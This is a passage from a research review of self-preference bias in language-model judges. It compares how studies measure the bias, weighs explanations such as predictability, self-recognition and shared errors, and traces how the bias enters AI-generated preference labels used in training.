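| GPT-4, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

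Measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average, and only about half of the original findings were still statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the drop to the judges' uncertainty about hard questions, which affects their votes no matter which model wrote the wrong answer.

Some judges remain more biased than the 89.6% average reduction suggests. On MATH500, the average reduction was 98.8%, but seven of the 11 judges had reductions above 100% because they preferred other models' wrong answers to their own. These offset judges like Qwen2.5-72B, whose self-preference fell by 63%, leaving a difference of 20 points. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still showed significant self-preference, including the largest Qwen and Llama models.

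Strong judges give few wrong answers, so their results rest on few questions. Qwen2.5-72B's figure for MATH500 comes from only 20 questions. The matching is also imperfect, because one wrong answer can be more obviously wrong than another. To check whether this mattered, the researchers used only other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise.

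The matching is hardest to trust for summaries, because they have no correct answer and GPT-5.2, which judged which summary was better, comes from the same developer as GPT-4. If GPT-5.2 tends to prefer the same summaries as GPT-4, it would rate a GPT-4 summary as worse only when it was clearly bad. GPT-4 might then reject that summary because it was bad, which would produce a negative difference even if GPT-4 favoured its own summaries.

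The comparison also raises doubts about asking judges to reason first as a remedy. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length beforehand. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and compared the results with votes for other models' wrong answers. Self-preference fell in some cases but rose in others, notably for Qwen models.

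### Answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to pick its own more often. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart.

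Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted only choices that stayed the same when the order changed. As a baseline, they gave the same judge pairs of equally good answers by two other models, with one of the two designated as the target:

bias = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (share of pairs where it picks the target in both orders)

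LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero. Larger or more capable models were not reliably less biased.

Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they intended it to. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so a preference for long answers raises the rate when the target is the longer answer and lowers it when the target is the shorter one. These effects cancel, leaving about half the proportion of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. The baseline corrects for inconsistent judging, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still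 get a positive score, and one that prefers long answers but writes short ones could get a negative score.

"Equal quality" is also approximate. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the threshold. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose hard cases for this check, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher.

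They also tested a remedy on the judges with the largest biases. The judge compares the two answers on each of the five qualities separately, must choose a winner each time, and picks the answer that wins most of them as the overall winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The researchers describe their baseline as a method in which the judge scores each answer on its own, so the remedy changes two things. The judge now compares the answers directly, and it chooses a winner for each quality. Either change could explain the improvement.

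### The same answer under different judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* avoids having to find two equally good answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question from first to eighth without being told who had written them. Quality cancels out because the study compares different judges' rankings of a single answer:

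bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

First place is rank 1, so a positive value means the writer ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The average was +1.22 places, and all eight judges, five of which are shown in the table, had positive scores. The average ranks are estimates derived from the study's win rates and biases.

| Judge | Win rate it gave its own answers | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from other judges | Bias |
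|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate but only the fourth-largest bias, because the other judges also ranked its answers first more often than any other model's. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers in the bottom half, but still higher than the other judges did, a bias that its win rate would not have shown.

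This measure has a ceiling, as the DBG score does. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers in about second place, so its bias score could not have been much above +1. The +0.97 in the table is close to that maximum, so the measure can't show whether Claude Opus 5 is less biased than the GPT models.

The researchers changed the instructions in two ways. In the main test, judges scored each answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness before ranking it. Removing these criteria on 100 of the questions left the average bias almost unchanged, at +1.26. Showing judges the name of the model that wrote each answer, on another 200 questions, lowered the average bias slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent self-preference.

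The bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. It did not clearly change with conversation length.

Scores can give a different impression from ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, out of 5, than other judges gave them, but it still ranked them above almost everything else. The likely reason is that it scored everyone's answers severely. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific tasks, corrects for severity by taking the difference between two gaps:

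excess = (judge's score for itself − its average score for others) − (the same gap in the other judges' scores)

In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the two other judges ranked it fourth. *K-Bench* acknowledges that the difference could come from family preference or from a genuine disagreement about quality.

The medical results are ambiguous in the same way. A judge that gives more weight to caution than other judges do will probably also write more cautious answers and rank them higher. If physicians agreed with its rankings, the other judges would be wrong. A planned physician review was incomplete when the study appeared, so there is no human standard yet for checking the judges' rankings.

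### Studies that found no self-preference

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having models choose story ingredients without writing any text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 ingredients from a list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model made 30 such selections. All ten then rated every selection from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

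Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings than they gave others'. The largest gap was Kimi K2.6's, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a model that adjusts for each judge's severity and each selector's quality:

rating = baseline + β × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

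With all ten judges, β was 0.181, a small but significant preference. Two of the judges gave nearly every selection one of two neighbouring ratings, so they barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. Without them, β was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Individual judges can be biased even when the average is zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let β differ between them, the average was again not significant, but β varied considerably, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. Some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down, as in the equal-quality study by Yang and colleagues.

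In the second part of the experiment, judges saw a selection labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and the label was sometimes false. Ratings averaged 4.92 with the first label and about 4.5 with the second, whoever had made the selection. In the medical study, by contrast, revealing model names slightly reduced the bias. The results may differ because a model may not reliably connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, while "your own selection" is unambiguous.

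*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models answered each question, two of them from the same families as some of the judges. The researchers measured how far a judge rated its family's answer above the average for that question, then subtracted the same difference in the human ratings and in the other judges' ratings. The remaining preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, and chance could easily explain it.

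This is a tight limit, and the study used human ratings. But the judges were poor at the task, with an average correlation of only 0.09 between their ratings and the human ones, so subtracting the human ratings may not have removed much of the difference in quality. The result also covers only two model families, in languages where judges may be less familiar with any answer.

### Why the results differ

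Several of these disagreements arise because the studies count different things as bias. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues count any vote for the judge's own wrong answer, even if the judge would have voted for the same mistake by another model. Roytburg and colleagues exclude such votes, which removes most of the effect. The medical study measures how far each judge departs from the opinion of other judges, so it also counts honest disagreement about what makes a good answer. It therefore makes sense that the medical study found a bias in every judge, while the comparison of wrong answers found one in only some.

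The material matters too, because judging advice or a story depends more on taste than judging a mathematics problem. Roytburg and colleagues report somewhat smaller reductions for open-ended tasks (68% for truthfulness, 79% for following instructions and 83% for translation) than for mathematics and code (89%). MMLU is an exception, because a strong preference remained even though its questions have correct answers. The researchers suggest that the style of the models' explanations may be responsible.

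Style could also explain why the bias disappeared in the story-ingredient experiment, where all the sentences were written in advance. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found further evidence for the role of style when they had another model rewrite both answers in a single style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Some preference remained after rewriting, though poor judging may explain part of it for the smaller model.

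Some studies that report no bias could not have detected a modest one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, both wrote and judged summaries. The study found no self-preference but could detect only effects about as large as the ordinary disagreements between its judges, which reached 15 percentage points. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a similar limit in a study by Guey and Bougault, which used a program to check answers from four model families. That study found no self-preference but could not rule out effects smaller than 13 points. The family preferences in *Who Judges Matters* were all below 9 points, so either study could have missed preferences of that size.

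Comparing models with one another can also miss a preference they all share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that models prefer model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If every judge on a panel overrates such text by the same amount, each will agree with the panel and appear unbiased. In another of their datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues found that on subjective criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high. A panel of models can show whether a judge favours its own answers more than other models do, but detecting a bias shared by the whole panel requires human ratings.

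## Is the cause predictability, self-recognition or something else?

Several studies still find that judges favour their own answers, or those of related models, after adjusting for quality. There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true:

- **Predictability.** The judge rewards text that is predictable to it, whoever wrote it, and its own text usually is.
- **Self-recognition.** The judge can tell which answer is its own and favours it for that reason.
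- **Shared standards or errors.** The judge agrees with the answer because the model that wrote it has the same ideas about what is good or true.
- **Quality.** Better text is both more predictable and more highly rated, so some of the apparent bias is good judgement that the study failed to adjust for.

They make different predictions about what would change the judge's preference.

| Explanation | Rewording the judge's answer without changing its meaning | Another model giving the same answer in different words | Changing only the author's name |
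|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Weaker preference if the new wording is less predictable | Weaker preference, unless the wording is equally predictable | No change |
| Self-recognition | Weaker preference if the judge no longer recognises the answer | No preference | Preference follows the name |
| Shared standards or errors | No change | Same preference | No change |
| Quality | No change, unless the rewording makes the answer worse | Same preference if the answer is equally good | No change |

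### Mediator or common cause?

Wataoka and colleagues favoured the predictability explanation because their judges' verdicts varied with perplexity in much the same way whether or not the judge had written the answer. But a link between predictability and verdicts can arise in two ways. Predictability may be a mediator, in which case a judge's own text is more predictable to it and gets a better verdict for that reason. Or a common cause, such as quality, may make text both more predictable and more likely to get a good verdict.

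It is hard to tell from statistics alone whether a judge prefers predictable text or a style that is common in its own family's answers. Suppose a judge likes answers that open with a summary, choosing them 60% of the time and other answers 40% of the time, regardless of how predictable they are. If 80% of its own family's answers open with a summary, they will win 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If only 40% of other families' answers do, those will win 48% of the time.

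Suppose also that the answers with summaries happen to be the predictable ones. The judge would then show no family preference among equally predictable answers. Adjusting for predictability would remove the whole 8-percentage-point gap, even though predictability did not influence any verdict.

This problem affects the main result on predictability in *Who Judges Matters*, the study of four open model families judging one another. Answers from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token under the judge's model, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. The researchers then estimated how much sharing a family with the judge helped an answer, with and without an adjustment for likelihood:

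log-odds of winning = β × (1 if judge and writer share a family, otherwise 0) + λ × (likelihood advantage) + other adjustments

Without the likelihood term, β was 0.299, so sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. Adding the term reduced β by 61%, to 0.116, which corresponds to an increase in odds of about 12%. The researchers decline to say that predictability causes 61% of family preference.

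One of their reasons is that there may be a common cause. Another is that likelihood may partly measure quality that the judge is right to reward. They adjusted for quality in several ways, including by using human verdicts on some of the pairs, but people often disagreed about which answer was better, so these adjustments could have missed smaller differences in quality.

Their third reason is that in a model of log-odds, adding a variable that helps predict the outcome can change the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other variables. This usually makes the other coefficients larger, so it probably did not produce the drop. But it means the ratio of the two coefficients isn't a proportion of the effect.

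The true share could also be higher than 61%. The researchers calculated likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each answer, and adjusting for such a rough measure of predictability removes only part of predictability's effect. The 0.116 that remained was statistically significant, but it could reflect this imprecision, self-recognition among related models, shared standards, or all three.

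Another approach compares answers that are similarly predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* did this with nine open models judging whether outputs met specific requirements. It divided how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a value of 1 means no self-preference.

Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to the judge, the ratio was 1.48 for programming (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following instructions. So in programming, judges favoured their own outputs even over others that were highly predictable. This comparison is approximate, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within that quarter. The estimates for less predictable outputs are too imprecise to be useful.

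### Training judges to recognise their own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether self-recognition causes self-preference. In the paper, a model "recognises" its own writing if it can tell it apart from other text, whether or not it has any concept of itself.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it was asked which summary it had written and which was better. The score for each question was the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair.

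Before any extra training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles from one dataset. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in proportion to self-recognition. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

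They considered whether causation might run the other way, with models recognising their summaries because those summaries were better. If so, models that became better at recognition should also have become better writers. But the trained models' summaries did not improve. On average, judges gave them a preference score of 0.46 against the original models' summaries, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

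Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship: choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the one that was easier to read. They trained others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which the researchers see as evidence that the link is not an artifact of training.

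The similarity of the prompts may also explain that result. Every task showed the model two summaries and asked it to answer "1" or "2". A model trained to choose the longer summary may keep doing so when the question changes. If its own summaries tend to be longer, its scores for self-recognition and self-preference would rise together, even though neither caused the other. Similarly, a model trained to identify its own summary may keep choosing it when asked which summary is better.

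Training also made the models more confident, which could have a similar effect because the scores are averages of probabilities. If a model leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions, with scores of 0.55, greater confidence might raise both scores to 0.8.

The experiment shows that training can change self-recognition and self-preference together, as we would expect if recognition caused self-preference, but it does not show that judges without such training favour their own answers because they recognise them. Panickssery and colleagues say that their evidence does not fully establish the causal claim, and that they did not adjust for the true quality of the summaries.

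More recent evidence from untrained judges is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also asked its judges whether they had written each output. In programming, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This large difference is consistent with self-recognition as the cause. For following instructions, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, which are too close to show a difference. For medical conversations, they were 1.01 and 0.78, so judges were harsher on their own outputs when they did not recognise them, but hardly favoured those they did. Even in programming, a judge may be more likely to claim code that it thinks is correct, so its agreement with the code could explain both the claim and the favourable judgement.

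### The same text under different labels

Panickssery and colleagues tested more directly whether the author's identity matters by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the summary labelled as their own. On CNN/Daily Mail, and with Llama 2 on either dataset, the swap made no clear difference.

Chae and colleagues ran a larger version of this test in their experiment with story ingredients, where models chose from a list of existing sentences and so left no writing style to recognise. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs in which it had given nearly equal ratings to one of its own selections and one of another model's. The judge then rated every selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with "another language model". They estimated three effects:

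rating = baseline + β₁ × (label says "own") + β₂ × (selection is really its own) + β₃ × (both) + judge effect + selection effect

The label raised ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Real authorship made almost no difference (0.02), and neither did the combination of the two (−0.01). All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own and lower ratings to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings under the first label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the second.

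The judge read the same sentences under both labels, so predictability, shared standards and quality can't explain the change in its verdict. The experiment therefore shows that information about authorship can change a verdict on its own.

It doesn't show that judges use such information when nobody gives it to them. Without labels, the judges showed no significant self-preference on average after adjustments. Chae and colleagues suggest that the judges could not recognise their own choices, although a simple program identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

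Chae and colleagues also treat the result without labels as evidence against the predictability explanation. Each model tended to choose a characteristic set of sentences, so they argue that its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But a model may often choose a sentence whose words it does not easily predict, and all the sentences came from the same list. The experiment therefore provides some evidence against a preference for familiar ideas, but much less against a preference for predictable wording.

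Labelling a text as the judge's own can also lower some ratings while raising others. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty by 0.24 points and overall ratings by 0.20, but lowered ratings for feasibility by 0.12. The judges seem to associate their own proposals with more originality and less practicality.

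### Disguising the judge's answer

If judges recognise their own answers by style, changing the style should weaken their preference for them. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. The important cases are those where the judge's answer was wrong and the competing one was right.

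In these cases, judges chose their own wrong answers more often when they identified those answers as their own (r = 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows results for four of the nine judges they tested and includes only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer: original | Chose its own wrong answer: two synonyms | Identified its own answers: original | Identified its own answers: two synonyms |
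|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Thirty annotators compared 500 answers containing synonyms with the originals and found no overall difference in quality. Judges reacted more strongly to synonyms in their own answers than to those in answers by two other models.

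Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked by making the answers harder to recognise. The figures for Mistral-Small fit this explanation poorly. It hardly ever identified its own answers, yet it usually chose them when they were wrong. The synonyms reduced that preference by almost seven points, while recognition fell by about one.

A test with code raises the same doubt. Another model rewrote the judge's incorrect programs in a different style without changing what they did. When Llama-3.3-70B judged its programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose the correct program 22.7% of the time before the rewriting and 54.5% afterwards. Its ability to identify its own programs hardly changed (13.6% before and 14.3% afterwards). Judging from the percentages, this comparison appears to have used only about 22 problems, so it is weak evidence by itself.

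Predictability could explain these results as well as self-recognition does. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of replacing words with synonyms from programs that detect machine-written text. Some of these programs make small edits to a text and measure how much its perplexity changes under a model, because a large change suggests that the model wrote it. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms should therefore make the answer less predictable to that judge in particular. This would also explain why synonyms in other models' answers had less effect.

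The next experiment is harder to explain by predictability. Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. If judges favour familiar wording or a recognisable style, this should have removed much of the advantage of their own answers, but judges became more likely to choose their own wrong answers and better at identifying them.

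Mahbub and Feng argue that once style no longer separated the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. This is the simplest form of the shared-errors explanation. The judges may also have weakened the competing answers while rewriting them. The human quality check covered only the synonyms, so it can't rule this out.

To compare the influence of style and belief, the researchers also swapped the explanations, so that the judge explained the competitor's correct option and the competitor explained the judge's wrong one. The three larger judges in the main experiment became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own explanation. The two smaller judges became less accurate. Style and belief therefore both seem to affect verdicts, and their relative importance depends on the judge.

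### Models that make the same mistakes

If shared errors are part of the cause, judges should favour any model that makes similar mistakes, including models from other developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of similarity called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate they are:

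CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment matters because two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with five options. By chance, they would agree on the correct option 64% of the time and on a wrong option 1% of the time, a total of 65%. If they actually agree 72% of the time, CAPA is (0.72 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.2. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

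Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult questions that made sense with or without answer options. They measured the models' similarity and accuracy with the multiple-choice versions. The models then answered the same questions in free text, and nine judges marked those responses right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% compared with 41%). The pattern also appeared between models from different families. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was significant for all nine judges.

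A judge could choose its own wrong answer without recognizing its style, because a judge that shares a mistake will accept it from any model. This fits what Roytburg and colleagues found, that many judges choose another model's wrong answer about as often as their own.

But the study does not isolate the effect of shared errors. Models that make the same mistakes often have similar training, so they may also write in ways that are predictable to one another. Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy but not for the likelihood of the written answers, and a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions may only partly reflect the quality of what it writes. Adding likelihood to their analysis would show how closely shared errors and predictability overlap, although it would face the same problem of common causes as *Who Judges Matters*.

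Goel and colleagues also found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this continues, choosing a judge from another family will protect less against shared errors than it does now.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to separate the explanations would have to change how predictable an answer is to the judge while keeping its meaning, quality and authorship the same. It could start with answers written by people, so that no judge could be choosing its own work. A third party would write two versions of each answer with the same claims and about the same length, and human readers would confirm that neither was better.

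The test would be stronger with two judges, X and Y, if one version were more predictable to X and the other more predictable to Y. If each judge chose the version more predictable to it, that would be good evidence for the predictability explanation. If both chose the same version, the likely reason would be a difference in quality that the readers had missed. If neither had a preference, predictability would probably not be an important cause. Asking the judges whether they had written either version would check for mistaken self-recognition.

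Such pairs are hard to produce, partly because text that is predictable to one model tends to be predictable to others. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more predictable each of their stories was to a fully trained model than to the untrained version of that model. The results from their two model families correlated at 0.68 for one set of stories and 0.80 for the other. Their attempts to vary predictability while keeping quality equal failed because many of the less predictable stories were incoherent. *Who Judges Matters*, also from September 2026, describes an experiment of this kind as the test still needed. No published study appears to have completed one with model judges.

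The closest completed work concerns retrievers, the models search engines use to score a document's relevance to a query. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures produced less predictable text, but human annotators found few differences in quality. In all three datasets, one widely used retriever gave lower relevance scores as average perplexity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

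Small changes in meaning could still have affected these results, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect with an instrumental variable. This is something that changes the suspected cause but should affect the outcome in no other way. They used the document's source, S, which is 1 for a model's rewrite and 0 for the human original. The method has two steps, in which P is perplexity and R is the relevance score:

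predicted P = β₁ × S

R = β₂ × (predicted P) + remainder

A negative β₂ means that lower perplexity raises the score. The estimated β₂ was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 combinations of six retrievers and three datasets.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a document's source affects its relevance score only through perplexity. With two sources, β₂ is the difference in average relevance score between rewrites and originals, divided by the difference in average perplexity. If rewriting also made documents clearer or changed their vocabulary, the method would attribute those effects to perplexity. The temperature experiment avoids comparing human text with model text, but temperature may change more than predictability, as the incoherent stories showed.

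Two later studies question the predictability explanation even for retrievers. Wang and colleagues had measured perplexity with BERT, an older language model. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) measured it with each retriever's own network and tested whether the retriever scored the more predictable of two passages higher. The retrievers did so about half the time or less, no better than chance. The study traces their preference for machine-written text to the later stage of training in which they learn to match queries with documents.

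*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also identifies this stage as a plausible contributor, but not the only cause. Its experiments changed the irrelevant documents that a retriever sees during training. The paper cautions that this can also change how difficult the examples are and how closely they match the query's topic, so the experiments could not isolate one cause either.

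## How does familiarity enter preference labels made by AI?

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts also train it on the judge's biases. AI feedback began with pairwise preferences, as Lambert notes, though developers now also have models grade answers against written criteria. Familiarity can affect a preference label when a model writes the responses, when a judge compares or scores them, and when the developer decides which pairs to keep.

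### The original recipes

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, was an early example of preference labelling by AI. One model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour. A judge model then read the conversation, a principle to apply and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The researchers rescaled the judge's probabilities for the answers "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, would give a label of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only a winner.

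The judge produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people produced 135,296 for helpfulness. Each of the judge's comparisons used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". This is close to choosing the more probable text, and the judge was typically a model trained only to predict text.

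Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI labels with human ones. They asked Google's PaLM 2 models to choose between two summaries or two chatbot replies, usually after writing an explanation, and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to "1" and "2". They showed the model every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one.

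The largest model agreed with human labels on 78.0% of the summary pairs, while earlier research found that people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The comparison favours the model because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where a person was highly confident about which summary was better. Agreement is probably lower on pairs that are closer in quality.

Showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders largely cancels a preference for one position, since each response appears once in each position. It doesn't cancel a preference for familiar text, because a response is about as predictable in one position as in the other.

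### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Many newer recipes score several responses to a prompt, then label the highest-scoring one "chosen" and a lower-scoring one "rejected". *UltraFeedback* (2023) is an older dataset of this kind that developers still use. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored all 255,864 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

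Practice varies across four more recent reports. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a Chinese model series, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open American series, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a model for Cantonese, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project.

| Recipe | Writers of the responses | How the winner is chosen | Conditions for keeping a pair |
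|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat | A pool of models; the rejected response always comes from a TeleChat model | Scores from a model judge | Scores at least 2 points apart |
| Olmo 3, judged pairs | A pool of 23 open models | GPT-4.1 | A deliberate contrast in quality |
| Olmo 3, unjudged pairs | Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model always wins | Filters on topic and on mentions of the model's identity |
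| CantoneseLLM v2 | The model in training, four times | Scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash | Combined scores at least 1 point apart, and a longer chosen answer |
| LLM-jp-4 | The model in training, four times | Scores out of 10 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Best score above 6, scores at least 2 apart, and neither answer over 1.5 times as long as the other |

The LLM-jp-4 conditions applied to its helpfulness data, and its safety data had looser conditions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 version trained for ordinary conversation used about 125,000 pairs of each kind.

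Some developers still involve people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), model judges from several companies labelled pairs after seeing up to eight similar examples from a trusted set. But the CantoneseLLM v2 team collected no human preference labels because it lacked the resources.

### The choice of writers

A judge can favour its own model's writing only if that writing is among the candidates. GPT-4 was the judge in UltraFeedback, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) lists it among the models that wrote the responses, so GPT-4 scored some of its own answers. If each of the 17 models was equally likely to be chosen, this happened for about a quarter of the prompts.

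When all the candidates come from the model being trained, as for LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM v2, the judge can't favour one model's answers over another's, but it can still favour whichever of the four answers is most predictable to it.

The unjudged Olmo 3 pairs avoid the judge's bias but introduce a different one. Every chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B, so any habit that distinguishes its writing from the smaller model's counts as better, whether or not it improves the answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines this problem and presents a dataset with several writers for the chosen responses and several for the rejected ones, which makes it harder for a model to learn the preference from such habits alone.

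### A simple model of a biased verdict

Model judges often favour text that is predictable to them, although studies disagree about how much. The logistic function σ from the Bradley-Terry model can show what this would do to a label:

P(A wins) = σ( q + λ × ℓ )

Here q is how much better response A is than response B, and ℓ is A's log-likelihood under the judge minus B's. The number λ sets how strongly the judge responds to predictability. If λ is zero, the judge's choice depends only on quality and random error.

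Suppose A is better by 0.5, but B is more predictable by 15 nats, the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms. That may sound like a lot, but spread over 300 tokens it is a difference of only about 5% in perplexity. With λ = 0.05:

without the bias: σ(0.5) = 0.62

with the bias: σ(0.5 − 0.05 × 15) = σ(−0.25) = 0.44

The better response has gone from probable winner to probable loser.

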